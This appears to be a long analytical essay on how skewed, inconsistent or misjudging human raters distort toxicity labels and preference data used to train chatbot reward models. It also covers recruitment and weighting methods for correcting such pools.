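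Quality control that rewards agreement can make this worse. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used CrowdTruth, a method that gives higher scores to raters who agree with others, to remove 25 low-scoring raters from VOICED. This inevitably raised nearly every measure of agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that such filtering removes disagreement. If most of a pool shares a false impression of Republicans, the few raters who know better will look careless.

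### How much of the error is noise?

The calculation above treats the Republicans' majority vote as the truth, but that vote came from only about six people per comment. Pandita and colleagues measured agreement between individual raters across the whole dataset and found that Republicans agreed with one another least. Alpha for their own reactions was 0.139, compared with 0.176 for Democrats and 0.208 for Independents.

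This limits how well anyone could have predicted the vote. Suppose a second panel of six Republicans rated the same comments. The expected correlation between the two panels' average ratings is

(6 × 0.139) / (1 + 5 × 0.139) = 0.49.

Two panels' majority votes would match less closely than their averages, because majority votes discard information about how divided each panel was. So a second panel of Republicans might not have matched the first much better than Democrats (kappa 0.37) and Independents (0.35) did. This estimate is rough because the alpha covers all the comments, while the two kappas cover only the general ones.

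Comparing individuals gives the same impression. Agreement between one Independent's prediction about Republicans and one Republican's own rating was 0.163, slightly higher than agreement between two Republicans' ratings. For a Democrat's prediction, it was 0.127. Chance variation in the Republicans' votes would also make Independents and Democrats appear wrong on the same comments, so it may account for some of their shared error.

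Predictions seem to have failed more badly on the abortion comments, but Democrats may have been too divided for a majority vote to mean much. Republicans and Independents agreed strongly about what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, yet their predictions had almost no relation to what Democrats said. Nothing else matched the Democrats' ratings of these comments either, including the other groups' own reactions. One comment accused "Fricking Dems" of planning to count abortions as Covid deaths. All the Independents who rated it called it offensive, but only two thirds of the Democrats did.

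VOICED is therefore good evidence that raters can agree with one another without matching the labels of the group they are judging, but weaker evidence that they had false beliefs about that group. The researchers released every rater's individual answers, so someone could split the Republican raters of each comment in half and see how well the two halves match. The gap between that match and how well outsiders match Republicans would better measure how badly outsiders misjudge them.

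The Republican raters are also a particular subset of Republicans. Like the rest of the pool, they worked on Mechanical Turk. Most raters in the study were White, and the largest age group was 25 to 34. Someone who accurately pictured older Republicans in a small town could easily fail to match these raters.

### Letting one group answer for another

Pandita and colleagues suggest a use for vicarious annotation. A developer could test whether one group predicts another's reactions well. If it does, the developer can hire fewer raters from the second group and use the first group's predictions to fill the gap. If it doesn't, the developer has to find a better stand-in or recruit from every group.

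Independents predicted the other two groups best across the whole dataset. When predicting Republicans, the majority of Independents matched the Republican majority at 0.354, compared with 0.247 for Democrats. Independents were only slightly better than Republicans at predicting Democrats (0.353 against 0.330). Pandita and colleagues suggest that Independents may include fewer people with extreme views, which could explain why they agreed more with one another.

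Weerasooriya and colleagues had ranked Republicans worst at predicting others, while Pandita and colleagues ranked Democrats worst. The rankings probably differ because the earlier one used the general comments and the later one used all of them, though the two analyses also measured agreement slightly differently. On abortion, Democrats predicted both other groups no better than chance, whereas Republicans predicted Independents slightly better than chance. How well one group can stand in for another seems to depend on the subject. Agreement between Independents' predictions and Republicans' actual judgments fell from 0.35 on general comments to 0.15 on abortion, so a developer who tested Independents only on general comments would overestimate how well they predict Republicans on abortion.

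The test also requires some raters from the group that the developer hopes to hire less often. If only a handful of them rate each comment, the test will be noisy, and a good stand-in may look bad or a bad one may look good. Pandita and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how many raters from each group are enough.

Even a stand-in who passes the test is different from a member of the group. Hiring more Republicans brings the label closer to what Republicans think, while hiring more Independents to stand in for them only brings it closer to what Independents believe Republicans think.

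Pandita and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves. Some insults are dog whistles, coded so that the target will notice them but most other people won't. A group that has never heard of a coded insult can't predict the reaction to it. If a developer used the most agreeable outsiders to save money, the labels would be least reliable for the best-disguised comments. The researchers conclude that relying more on Independents is probably the wrong choice wherever such language is likely.

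### What could cause the mispredictions

None of these researchers reports whom the raters knew. Weerasooriya and colleagues recorded party, gender, race and age, and Forbes and colleagues also asked about household size and where workers lived. Sap and colleagues measured the raters' attitudes. A Democrat in VOICED might have had mostly Republican friends or no Republican friends.

The simplest account based on social circles is that people assume others react as their own friends do. If a rater's friends react much as the rater does, the rater's predictions for another group should resemble the rater's own reactions. VOICED tests this indirectly. On the abortion comments, Independents would have scored 0.36 if they had projected their own reactions onto Republicans. They scored 0.15, so they must have predicted differences that weren't there. Careless guessing could also have lowered the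 score, but it can't explain why Republicans and Independents agreed so closely about what would offend Democrats.

An exaggerated idea of how groups differ is the opposite of projection, but it can spoil a consensus label just as easily. In the two-group example, suppose a rater in A knows that 30% of her own group objects to the comment. If she thinks B is just like A, she will estimate that 30% of the public objects. If she thinks 90% of B objects, her estimate will be

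0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 54%,

and she will wrongly answer that most people object. The true figure for B is 70%. In both cases her mistake is about B, but it moves her estimate of the public in opposite directions.

Hostility is one possible source of such exaggeration. Weerasooriya and colleagues cite earlier research in which dislike of the other party affected hiring, scholarships and the choice of a partner, and they ask whether it also affects predictions of offence. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans might assume they enjoy insults that in fact bother them. The researchers did not measure how raters felt about the other party, so they could not test this.

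Stereotypes could have the same effect without hostility. People learn about the other party from television, social media and politicians, and all three have reasons to show its most extreme members. Two groups that follow the same news could pick up the same false impression without knowing each other, which would produce the kind of agreement VOICED found.

These explanations are compatible. A rater with no Republican friends has less personal experience to weigh against what she sees on television, and may find it easier to dislike Republicans. Her social circle would then contribute indirectly to the error in her prediction. This is plausible, but the toxicity data would look much the same if social circles played no part.

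A better test would be to ask raters how many of their regular contacts support each party, then compare people in the same party who have many or few contacts in the other. If social circles matter, those with more contacts in the other party should predict it better, even after allowing for hostility and news habits. The result would still be uncertain because people who are good at understanding others may make friends across party lines more easily, and people don't always describe their circles accurately. But the question would have added only a few seconds to a VOICED task that typically took 23 minutes.

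## Helpfulness ratings and preference comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly ask raters which of two replies is better. A rater who picks the reply she likes doesn't need to know what anyone else thinks. On the face of it, then, misjudged consensus can't affect this kind of data, however one-sided her social circle is.

### Why the error may not arise

The instructions in several recent projects support this sceptical view. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer "they would prefer to receive". The 3,603 raters behind Community Alignment followed their own opinions, although *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that preference projects often supply a rubric instead. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), OpenAI sometimes bypasses hired raters by showing ChatGPT users two replies to their own question and asking which they prefer. Anthropic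 had already taken a similar approach, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes it as having let its early crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful.

A rater's friends may have shaped her taste over the years. It is still her taste, and that is what the developer asked for.

The make-up of the rater pool still matters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two unnamed chatbots at once, drawn from a set of 28, and choose between them. They weighted the results to match census data. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over.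 In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall, so a developer who recruited only young Americans would have picked the wrong chatbot even if no rater had misjudged other people's preferences. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and benefits if developers worry about recruitment, but they released their data for others to check.

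Differences between groups of raters can be small. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in short scenarios, and their choices showed similar tendencies across nationality, age and gender. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to use their own values to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, though much of the rest came from differences between the requests.

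### How beliefs about other people can get in

The sceptical argument holds only when raters answer for themselves, and some projects ask them to answer for someone else. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters read a description of a target user, chose which of two replies to a coding request served that user better, and judged how well each reply's tone suited the user. The description limits guesswork by giving raters some information about the user. Raters told to choose for "a typical user" have no such information and are answering a consensus question.

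Raters may also draw on their idea of the public even when not instructed to. Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether a politician is honest. A rater reports her own view if she judges whether the refusal was useful to her. But if she judges whether a chatbot should talk that way, her answer may depend on what she believes most people find polite, partisan or patronising.

Raters can read some instructions as a request for either their own opinion or their estimate of what others would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked Malaysian participants for "your personal judgment and lived experience", then asked whether each reply was acceptable "in the Malaysian context". A participant who liked a reply but thought most Malaysians would object to it could reasonably have answered either way.

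It is hard to tell from the ratings which reading people used. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Conservatives found the replies more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both measures than White participants did. The groups may have reacted differently to the replies, or they may have had different ideas of how much sensitivity other people expect. Either way, models trained on different groups' ratings differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity or emotional awareness.

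The developer can also misjudge consensus, even when no rater does. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Google's aim that Gemini's reward models should "align with human preferences as closely as possible", but finds little information about which humans supplied the preferences. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out that few public preference datasets include detailed demographics, so outsiders can rarely check who the raters were. If 62% of an unrepresentative pool prefers a reply and the developer concludes that most people do, the developer may be wrong about public opinion even though every rater answered honestly.

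### What a skewed pool does to a reward model

The two-group example shows how this mistake ends up in a chatbot. Suppose that 30% of group A and 70% of group B prefer reply X, and the rest prefer reply Y. In the whole population, 46% prefer X, so Y is slightly more popular. In a pool that is 20% A and 80% B, 62% prefer X.

The scoring formula introduced earlier is the Bradley–Terry model. Its pooled form gives each reply the same score for all raters and predicts that a share s = 1 / (1 + e^−d) of raters will prefer reply X to reply Y, where d is X's score minus Y's.

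If a share p of the raters actually chose X, training looks for the d that makes their choices most likely, which means maximising

p ln(s) + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p − s. As long as the model predicts too few choices of X, raising d improves the fit, and the best fit comes when s equals p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38) = +0.49 for the skewed pool and ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 for the population. The signs differ, so the reward model trained on the skewed pool favours the reply that most people like less.

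Now suppose the developer asks which reply most people would prefer. If raters mostly know people like themselves, as described earlier, and assume that the public resembles the people they know, everyone in A chooses Y and everyone in B chooses X.

| Question | Pool | Raters who choose X | Reward gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | Representative | 46% | −0.16 |
| Which do you prefer? | Skewed | 62% | +0.49 |
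| Which would most people prefer? | Representative | 40% | −0.41 |
| Which would most people prefer? | Skewed | 80% | +1.39 |

In the skewed pool, asking raters what most people prefer nearly triples the reward gap in favour of the less popular reply. The question would exaggerate the gap even if every rater knew the true figure, because they would all choose Y and the reward model would learn the largest gap that training allowed, although the public is almost evenly split. Comparisons can show how large a majority is only if raters report their own preferences.

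A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and won't fit any single pair this exactly. The calculation shows which way a skewed pool shifts the scores, and roughly by how much.

How much the chatbot changes depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the standard version of this training, the odds of giving X instead of Y are ideally multiplied by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving X and Y equally often. If β is 1, training on the skewed pool leads it to give X 62% of the time, which matches the pool's split. If β is 0.1, it gives X 99% of the time. With a representative pool and the same weak penalty, it would give X only 17% of the time.

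Developers commonly set some of the raters' choices aside and test whether the reward model predicts them, but this test would not catch the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about how raters' working conditions might affect their choices, points out that such a test cannot reveal a bias if the same raters supplied both the training and the test data. Here, a reward model that favours X would match 62% of the choices set aside, and one that favours Y would match only 38%. But the first would match 46% of the public's choices and the second 54%, so a developer who relied on the test would keep the worse model.

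### Standing in for welfare claimants

The best experiment on people who choose on behalf of others is about welfare rather than chatbots. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked participants whether public servants or an AI system should handle applications for benefits, when the AI would be faster but would wrongly reject more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

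In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming welfare, each judged 36 combinations of speed and error, such as an AI that was one week faster with 5% more wrongful rejections, or six weeks faster with 30% more. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer from their own position or from the other group's. Non-claimants who answered as claimants read the same words as real claimants, "You are applying for a social benefit". In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, judged 20 combinations.

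| Points on the 100-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| How much more non-claimants favoured the AI than claimants did | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' error when answering as claimants | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' error when answering as non-claimants | −4.8 | −0.9 |

Non-claimants in both countries thought claimants were more willing to accept the AI than they were. Dong and colleagues gave the British participants a reason to be careful by paying them an extra 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of the other group's real average. Claimants estimated non-claimants' willingness more accurately, and in Britain their small error was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

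Non-claimants' own answers would have been about 6 points too high as predictions of claimants' answers. Americans who tried to think like claimants did no better, and British people who tried reduced the error by only about a quarter. This comparison is rough because non-claimants answering for themselves judged an application by "someone else in your city", not one of their own.

These results are closer to vicarious annotation than to false consensus, because one group answers for another and the researchers check the result. False consensus concerns how two groups estimate the same figure. A 2024 draft was called *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, but the published title omits "false consensus".

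In the British study, non-claimants also said whether they knew anyone who was claiming benefits, had claimed other benefits in the past or expected to claim in the near future. Dong and colleagues found "no credible evidence" that any of these made people's answers more accurate. If people judge a group by the members they know, those who knew a claimant should have been more accurate, so the result counts against a simple account based on social circles.

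It is weak evidence, though. About 370 non-claimants answered as claimants, and their average error had a margin of about 1.5 points either way. If half of them knew a claimant, the two halves' errors would have had to differ by about 3 points to stand out from chance, so acquaintance could have removed half of the 4-point error without producing a detectable difference. Knowing one claimant also tells a person little about how claimants want an AI to process benefits unless the two have discussed it, and few people can have had that conversation.

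In a third study, which was more like a chatbot comparison, 800 Americans each chose between two AI programs 30 times, and the researchers estimated how much speed and accuracy affected their choices. Averaged over the five levels of extra speed, claimants were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose a faster program than one with no speed advantage, and non-claimants were about 12 points more likely. When non-claimants chose on claimants' behalf, they overstated the effect of speed by 8.2 points, putting it at about 14 points instead of 6.

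Non-claimants seem to have believed that claimants cared slightly more about speed than they themselves did, but claimants cared about half as much. Projection can't explain this error. Non-claimants may have reasoned, sensibly but wrongly, that people short of money want it quickly. Like the predictions about abortion comments in VOICED, these choices reflect a difference between groups that didn't exist. A reward model trained on them would favour fast systems more than claimants do. The statistical test rests on five values, one for each level of speed, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

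These errors are modest, at 4 to 8 points. They would rarely reverse a lopsided choice but could easily reverse one as close as 46 to 54.

### Raters who contradict themselves

People can also fail to report their own preferences reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared the same replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, while random choices would match at most 50% of the time. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

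If people had stable preferences but each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, two answers from the same person to the same question would match 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such mistakes make a majority look smaller without reversing it. In the two-group example, the share of the population choosing X would rise from 46% to 47.6% and the reward gap would move from −0.16 to −0.10, so Y would still win with enough answers.

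Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the problem is more basic, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on human ratings.) One rater in an existing dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

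The researchers then asked whether such inconsistency changes the labels, using the 100 raters from PluriHarms. These raters never saw the same request twice, so the researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that rater's ratings.

A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

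That headline figure is doubtful. In the paper's appendix, using only the consistent raters changes the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent raters changes it on 11. The headline may add the two, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

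The measure is also open to question because Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious requests. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them within a theme gets a high ratio and looks inconsistent, while one who reacts only to the theme looks consistent. Filtering out people with high ratios could therefore remove some of the most attentive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

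Inconsistency, whatever its true size, is a different error from misjudged consensus. An inconsistent rater reports her own view unreliably, whereas a rater who misjudges consensus may hold a firm and false belief about other people's views. Repeating a question catches inconsistency but not misjudged consensus. In the two-group example, a member of B whose friends mostly prefer X will say every time that most people prefer X. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

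### Acceptable replies that lose the vote

A developer can also lose information that raters reported correctly. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. A Malaysian might accept both answers. If raters have to pick a single winner, or the developer keeps only the most popular answer, the other answer looks like a mistake.

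Chua and colleagues measured how often this happens. Twenty Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies each had majority support. The reply in one of the three positions had majority support for 73 prompts but was the single winner for only 14.

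These figures are weaker evidence of shared opinion than they look. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, one participant accepted a losing reply about solidarity with Gaza at work because it weighed moral principle against the risk to a career. Replies also tied for first place on 44 of the 107 prompts, so the choice of a winner was often arbitrary.

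The point doesn't depend on the 79%. Suppose that 90% of people in the two-group example would be happy with either reply, and 54% like Y slightly better. A representative pool would correctly report that Y is more popular, and the reward model would learn the correct gap of −0.16. A chatbot trained with a weak enough penalty would then almost never give X. No rater has misjudged what others think, and a larger or more diverse pool would give the same result, as Chua and colleagues argue. To find out that most people would also accept X, the developer would have to ask each rater which replies she finds acceptable. Asking her which ones most people would accept would bring back the risk of misjudged consensus.

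## Recruiting and weighting raters

A developer can correct a skewed rater pool by hiring different people or by giving some raters' answers more weight. Both methods help mainly with questions about raters' own views, since neither changes whom the raters know.

### Whom to hire

A quota reserves a number of places for each group, as VOICED did for its three party groups. In the two-group example, quotas of 60 for A and 40 for B would set the proportions of the two groups, but not which members of each group apply. The first 60 members of A to apply may be very different from the rest of A.

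A probability sample deals with this better, because the developer draws names at random from a list of the target population, such as a civil register. The draw tends to balance traits that nobody thought to set a quota for, including whom people know. But people can still refuse the job. If 30% of invited objectors accept but only 20% of the other people invited do, 56% of the raters will be objectors.

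Small groups need to be oversampled. If a slur targets 5% of the population, a representative pool of 100 raters will include about five of the people it targets, and an estimate of the share of them who object could have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Making them 50 of the 100 raters cuts this to 7 points. To estimate the view of the whole population, the developer then has to give each of them a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1.9, which makes that estimate about as precise as one from 55 representative raters. If the label is meant to represent the people the slur targets, the developer doesn't need these weights.

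Developers can also limit how many raters come from one referral chain, meaning people who recruited one another. Raters in the same chain give correlated judgments, so 100 people from a few large chains provide only as much information as far fewer independent raters. The limit reduces this correlation, but developers need a record of who referred whom to apply it. It also won't correct a bias that all the chains share, for instance because they all started on the same forum.

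### Hiring for varied social circles

For consensus questions, a developer might also recruit people with mixed social circles by asking applicants how many of their regular contacts belong to each group.

Few people would pass a strict test. In the two-group example, people in A have 80% of their contacts in A, so a rater in A with ten contacts has about a 12% chance of having four or more in B. A rater in B with ten contacts has about a 5% chance of having six or more in A. Even raters who passed would see only ten people's reactions, so some would still find a majority objecting by chance.

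Raters who pass may also be unusual in other ways. A member of B whose friends are mostly in A may have come to react as her friends do, or may have chosen them because she already reacted that way. She could estimate public opinion better than most raters even though her own reaction is a poor guide to B's. It would be safer to use such raters for consensus questions and an ordinary representative pool for questions about raters' own views.

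No known study has examined raters' social circles and their labels together, so there is no direct evidence that this kind of recruitment works. The Konstanz students misjudged even their acquaintances' habits, which is some reason to doubt that it does.

### Recruiting through contacts

Some groups have no register from which to draw a sample. Health researchers who study people who inject drugs, for example, often use respondent-driven sampling, a planned method of recruiting participants through referrals.

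1. Researchers choose a few first participants, called seeds.
2. Each participant passes coupons to people they know in the group, and earns money for taking part and for each person who joins.
3. Everyone reports how many people in the group they know.
4. Researchers weight each answer by the inverse of that number.

If y is 1 for a participant who objects and 0 for one who doesn't, and d is the participant's number of contacts, the estimated share is

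Σ(y / d) / Σ(1 / d).

Well-connected people receive more coupons, so the sample needs weights. In the earlier case without homophily, where objectors have 20 contacts each and everyone else has 10, long referral chains would produce a sample in which 63% object. Giving each objector half as much weight as other people brings the estimate back to the true 46%.

The weights correct the share of participants who object, but not participants' impressions of others, which would still average 63% under any weights.

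The method also depends on conditions that are hard to check. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* lists several, including a connected network and participants who choose recruits at random from their contacts, and notes that many studies don't report enough to show whether the conditions were met. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021), in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*, collected data on 36,547 participants in 53 samples and found that the number of contacts participants reported was imprecise for people with more than 15. Someone with 18 contacts who reports 30 gets only 60% of the proper weight. Payments can also attract people who don't qualify, and Goel and Salganik (2009) mention that people who don't use drugs commonly try to join studies of drug users.

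Homophily makes the sample less informative, because people tend to recruit others like themselves. In the two-group example, let each person recruit one other. The correlation between the groups of successive recruits is 0.5, and it halves with each further step. Group membership accounts for 0.15 of the variation in objections, so the design effect for own views is about

1 + 2 × 0.15 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.3.

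The factor of 2 appears because each recruit resembles both the people before her in the chain and the people after her. The sample is about as precise as one with three quarters as many independent raters. If everyone in A answers a yes-or-no consensus question one way and everyone in B answers it the other way, the 0.15 becomes 1 and the design effect is 3.

Researchers using respondent-driven sampling once allowed for a design effect of 2, meaning twice the variance of a simple random sample. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects*, which draws on nine studies in six countries, warns that this may not be enough. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* describes a study that simulated recruitment in 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users and typically found 5 to 10 times the variance of a simple random sample. *Exploring the roles of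 men and masculinities in abortion*, a plan for a survey in Ghana, allows for a design effect of 10, which raises the number of men it needs from 79 to 789. In a simulation in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), raising homophily multiplied the variance of the estimates by 3.5. It also increased the bias when the seeds were unrepresentative, since their recruits resembled them.

Divisions that researchers didn't record can make a sample less precise than the usual calculation suggests. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) describes a network of two groups in which 16.7% of friendships cross the divide, but only half of each group has any of these friendships. For a sample of 100, the usual calculation gives a design effect (the variance relative to that of a simple random sample) of 4.88, while the true figure is 7.64. In a second network,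 the usual figure is 3.15 and the true one is 19.12, although more friendships (23.8%) cross the divide. A hundred recruits from that network give about as much precision as five independent ones. Hiring more people may help less than expected, since *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016) cites a proof that beyond a certain level of clustering, doubling the sample no longer halves the variance.

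Referral records aren't enough to measure raters' social circles. Yauck (2020) explains in *Sampling from Networks* that nobody can reliably estimate a network's homophily from referral data alone. A coupon shows only whom someone chose to recruit, so developers would also have to ask about that person's other contacts.

Respondent-driven sampling is most useful for reaching an affected group when no list of its members exists. In a general rater pool, it would introduce the correlation between raters that limits on referral chains are meant to prevent.

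### Weighting a skewed pool

Post-stratification needs no new raters. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow it from survey research. Each rater's weight is

the group's share of the population / the group's share of the pool.

In the skewed pool, 20% of raters are in A and 80% are in B. Raters in A get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and raters in B get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table assumes that raters report accurately on homophilous circles.

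| What the developer collects | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who object | 62% | 46% |
| Average share of raters' contacts who object | 54% | 46% |
| Share of raters who say most people would object | 80% | 40% |

The first two weighted figures match the true share. They are less precise than the size of the pool suggests, because 20 people now supply 60% of the result. The standard formula for the number of raters that a weighted pool is worth is

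(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / (20 × 9 + 80 × 0.25) = 50.

The developer could have got the same precision from 30 raters in A and 20 in B.

The 40% in the last row is B's share of the population, since everyone in B says yes. It does not estimate how many people object. If 10% of A objected instead of 30%, the true share of people who object would fall to 34%, but raters in B would still see a majority of their contacts (52%) objecting, so the weighted figure would stay at 40%.

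The weighted vote is right here only because the larger group is right. Suppose instead that 55% of A and 35% of B object, or 47% overall. Raters in A see 51% of their contacts objecting and say that most people would object, so the weighted vote is 60% yes, which is wrong. Developers who want a consensus estimate should ask raters what percentage of people would object, rather than whether most would.

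Eckman and colleagues tested whether weighting ratings also corrects a model trained on them. They took 3,000 tweets with many real ratings each and simulated two equally common kinds of people, one stricter and one more lenient than the original raters. A balanced dataset had six ratings from each kind per tweet. A skewed one had six lenient ratings and three strict ones per tweet, and the researchers corrected the imbalance by duplicating each strict rating. They trained a small language model on each dataset.

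For offensive language, the model trained on the repaired data predicted the share of people who would object about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Models trained on skewed data did worse, especially when the two kinds of people differed more. But all the models were about equally good at classifying language as offensive or inoffensive, so a developer who measured only that would not have noticed the skew.

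Results for hate speech, a much rarer label, were unstable, and copying did not help overall, though it seemed to help for tweets on which the original raters were closely divided. The whole test favoured weighting, because the researchers knew each simulated person's type, and only type separated strict people from lenient ones.

### How weighting fails

Real members of A differ from one another, and those in the pool may be untypical. Perhaps they are younger than the rest of A, or heard about the job from friends in B. Suppose that 50% of the A raters object, although only 30% of A as a whole does. The weighted share is

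0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%.

The unweighted figure would be 66%, so weighting helps, but the estimate still shows a majority where none exists. Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If 80% of the A raters objected, it would move the estimate from 72% to 76%, further from the true 46%. The developer would notice nothing wrong in either case, because the weighted pool has exactly the right proportions of A and B.

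Atypical social circles cause the same problem. Suppose the A raters' own reactions are typical of A, but half of their contacts are in B. They see 50% of their contacts objecting, and the weighted average of the circle reports is 53%. Correcting this would require weighting raters by the make-up of their circles, which would require a survey of whom people in the target population mix with.

Developers can weight by more traits, but the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and five ethnic groups make 200 combinations, so a pool of 100 raters leaves at least half of them empty. Weighting cannot represent a group that has no raters. Eckman and colleagues also point out that extra traits help only if they are related to the labels.

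### The objection that demographics explain little

Recruiting and weighting raters by group may not be worth the effort. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict each person's ratings, using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. One model learned from each rater's other ratings. A second also had the rater's group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third had randomly shuffled groups instead.

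The real groups made no significant difference. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the three models scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Eckman and colleagues mention later studies in which telling a language model a person's demographics also helped it only a little to imitate subjective judgements.

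The finding is only limited evidence against weighting. Orlikowski and colleagues' models already had each rater's own ratings, which made group membership largely redundant. The researchers say that groups can still provide useful base rates, and they did not test averages across raters, which are what weighting corrects.

A group difference that explains little of the variation between people can still produce the wrong majority in a skewed pool. Suppose that 40% of A and 55% of B object. The overall share is still 46%, but 52% of raters in the skewed pool object. Group membership explains only about 2% of the variation between people in this example, similar to what raters' traits explained in PluriHarms.

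Average ratings can differ between groups of raters. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared how different groups rated Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers rated 16.9% of them toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Women rated 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%.

More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) develops a measure of how much a group accounts for polarized ratings and applies it to four datasets. Race and gender repeatedly had significant effects. But the paper interprets a positive score as disagreement with other groups, while its formula gives positive scores to groups that are unusually divided among themselves. The highest score, for transgender raters, is also based on only 31 data points. In the two datasets with five or six ratings per comment, no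 possible grouping of the raters could explain some of the polarization, perhaps only because there were too few raters.

The objection is stronger when each comment has few raters. If 40% of A and 55% of B object to a comment, the skewed pool is 6 points off on average. Weighting removes this bias but adds noise. With 100 raters, weighting lowers the typical error from about 8 points to 7, but with ten raters, it raises the error from about 17 points to 22. Weighting can still help with ten raters if the developer trains on thousands of comments and B is stricter about most of them, because averaging over many comments tends to reduce the noise but not the bias.

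### How many raters, and how to combine them

Using three to five raters per item is common, and it hides a lot of disagreement. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 40 people judge the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations. The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. When opinion is evenly split, five randomly chosen raters will vote 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time.

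The number of raters needed depends on what the labels are for. Most recent research is about comparing two models rather than training one. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. For a fixed total number of ratings, they often got more repeatable results from fewer items with up to 100 ratings each.

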